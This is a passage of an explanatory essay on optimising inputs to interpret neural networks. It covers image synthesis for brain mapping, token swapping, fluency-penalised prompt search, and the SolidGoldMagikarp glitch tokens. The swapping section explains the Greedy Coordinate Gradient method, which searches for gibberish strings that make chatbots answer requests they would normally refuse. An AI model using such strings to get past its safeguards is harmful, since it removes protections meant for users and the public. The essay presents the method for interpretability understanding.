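Optimised images can also help researchers match the layers of a network to regions of the brain. Photographs that one layer represents similarly tend to be represented similarly by neighbouring layers too, which makes it hard to tell which layer a brain region resembles most. Peng, Norman and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing images to map neural networks to the human brain*, optimised 16 images together so that each of 12 layers of InceptionV1 would group them differently. For example, one layer might represent images 1 and 2 similarly, while another might do so for images 1 and 3. When 30 people viewed the images in a scanner, most layers matched limited areas of the brain, and these areas overlapped less than they did with photographs. Nobody has to interpret these images, so there is little risk that they will mislead a viewer.

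### Why gradient ascent fails on text

Language models have the opposite problem to brains, in that researchers can calculate every activation and gradient exactly but cannot make a small change to the input.

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token it looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, and it computes everything else from these lists. Gradient ascent can adjust the numbers, but the result will almost never be the embedding of a real token, because most points between embeddings, such as one a tenth of the way from "cat" to "dog", don't correspond to any token.

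Moving to the nearest real token afterwards doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an embedding is a single number v, the unit's activation is 2v − v², and the only two tokens are at v = 0 and v = 3. The activation peaks at v = 1, where there is no token. The nearest token is at 0, so a search that starts at 0 ends up back there. Moving to the other token lowers the activation from 0 to −3, even though extrapolating from the gradient at 0, which is 2, gives a rise of 6.

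Trying every text is impossible too. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 2 × 10⁵⁶ different prompts of 12 tokens.

### Blending tokens

One remedy is to let the search use mixtures of tokens. Each position in the prompt holds a set of weights over the whole vocabulary, and the model receives the weighted average of the embeddings. A position might start as 40% "cat", 35% "dog" and 25% other tokens. Gradient ascent can adjust the weights because they change smoothly, and the program gradually forces each position towards a single token.

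The weakness is that the model never saw mixtures of words in training. A blend of "cat" and "dog" may activate a unit in a way that neither word does, and the activation then drops sharply when the program settles on one of them. This resembles the static in unrestricted image searches, except that a blend of words isn't a possible text.

Bäuerle and Wexler tried to make feature visualisations for BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, in *What Does BERT Dream Of?* (2020). Early work of this kind did not lead to a catalogue of readable prompts comparable to the catalogue of images for InceptionV1. In *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (2024), Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar wrote that nobody had yet applied the technique successfully to language models, and attributed this to the discrete input.

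### Swapping tokens

The other remedy keeps real tokens throughout and replaces them one at a time. The gradient now serves only to suggest promising replacements. If g is the gradient of the activation with respect to the embedding at one position, replacing token a with token b should change the activation by roughly

(e_b − e_a) · g,

where e_a and e_b are the two embeddings. For a prompt of 12 tokens, the program can estimate all 600,000 possible single replacements in this way, run the model on a small number of the most promising ones, and keep the best. Running the model is essential because the estimate can be badly wrong, as in the example with tokens at 0 and 3.

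*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method, under the name Greedy Coordinate Gradient, to find strings that make chatbots answer requests they would normally refuse. The strings often look like gibberish. A search for text that excites a unit also tends to end in gibberish, just as optimising an image ends in static, because nothing in the objective favours readable results.

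Thompson and colleagues therefore added a penalty for unlikely text. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization, looks for prompts with a high value of

f(x) − λH(x),

where f(x) is the activation and H(x) is the model's average surprise at each token given the ones before it. Ordinary sentences have a low H and random strings a high one. Take three prompts with invented values:

| Prompt | Activation | Surprise | Score at λ = 0.2 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
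|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | 10 | 9 | 8.2 | 1 | −17 |
| Odd but readable | 8 | 5 | 7 | 3 | −7 |
| Ordinary sentence | 4 | 3 | 3.4 | 1 | −5 |

A small λ selects the gibberish, a medium one the odd but readable prompt, and a large one the ordinary sentence. The program runs the search for several values of λ together and returns the whole range of prompts, so a reader can see how much activation is lost with each gain in fluency. A single picture made with a fixed regulariser doesn't show this trade-off.

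Thompson and colleagues demonstrated the method on Phi-2, a fairly small language model from Microsoft. They produced prompts for single neurons, output tokens and directions in the model's activations, and compared them with the passages from a text collection that most excite the same targets. They consider slightly off-distribution prompts the main benefit. Suppose all the top passages for a neuron are legal contracts. A search not limited to the collection might produce a string of formal connectives that excites the neuron just as much, which would suggest that it responds to the connectives rather than to contracts.

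The penalty has a limitation similar to that of the learned priors for images. Surprise is calculated from Phi-2's own predictions, so a low value means that Phi-2 assigns the text a high probability, but the text may still not make sense to a person. Even a prompt that combines high activation with low surprise shows only one way to excite the neuron.

*ContextBench* (2025) suggests that the trade-off between effect and fluency is hard to avoid. It tests methods that rewrite a text to activate a chosen feature inside a language model or trigger a chosen behaviour, and scores both the effect and the fluency. Existing methods had difficulty achieving both. The variants of Evolutionary Prompt Optimization that balanced them best used a second language model, or a diffusion model that fills in gaps in text. The added model makes the text more readable, but the text then also reflects what that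 model learned about natural sentences, much as an optimised image reflects the generator used to make it.

### The tokens nobody could explain

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins made the best-known discovery from optimising prompts by accident in early 2023, while searching for prompts that would make a language model produce a particular word. Their program used gradients to adjust the prompt's embeddings and pulled them towards those of real tokens. To understand the space the program was searching, they grouped the tokens by their embeddings and noticed some strange ones close to the average embedding of the whole vocabulary. Their LessWrong post, *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, is named after one of them.

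Versions of GPT-3 often failed when asked to repeat these tokens. One version answered "distribute" when asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp". Other tokens led to evasive replies or insults.

The likely explanation is that OpenAI built the vocabulary from one set of text and trained the models on another. A string gets its own token if it is common enough in the text used to build the vocabulary, and "SolidGoldMagikarp" was the name of a Reddit user who posted very often in a counting forum. If the string hardly appears in the training text, training barely changes its embedding, and the model never learns what to do with it.

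A list of the passages that most excite a unit could hardly have revealed this problem, because it arises with tokens that the text almost never contains. The optimised prompts did not reveal it directly either, but the search led Rumbelow and Watkins to a part of the input space that ordinary text doesn't reach. They found the tokens by looking at the embeddings, and confirmed that something was wrong by typing them into a model.
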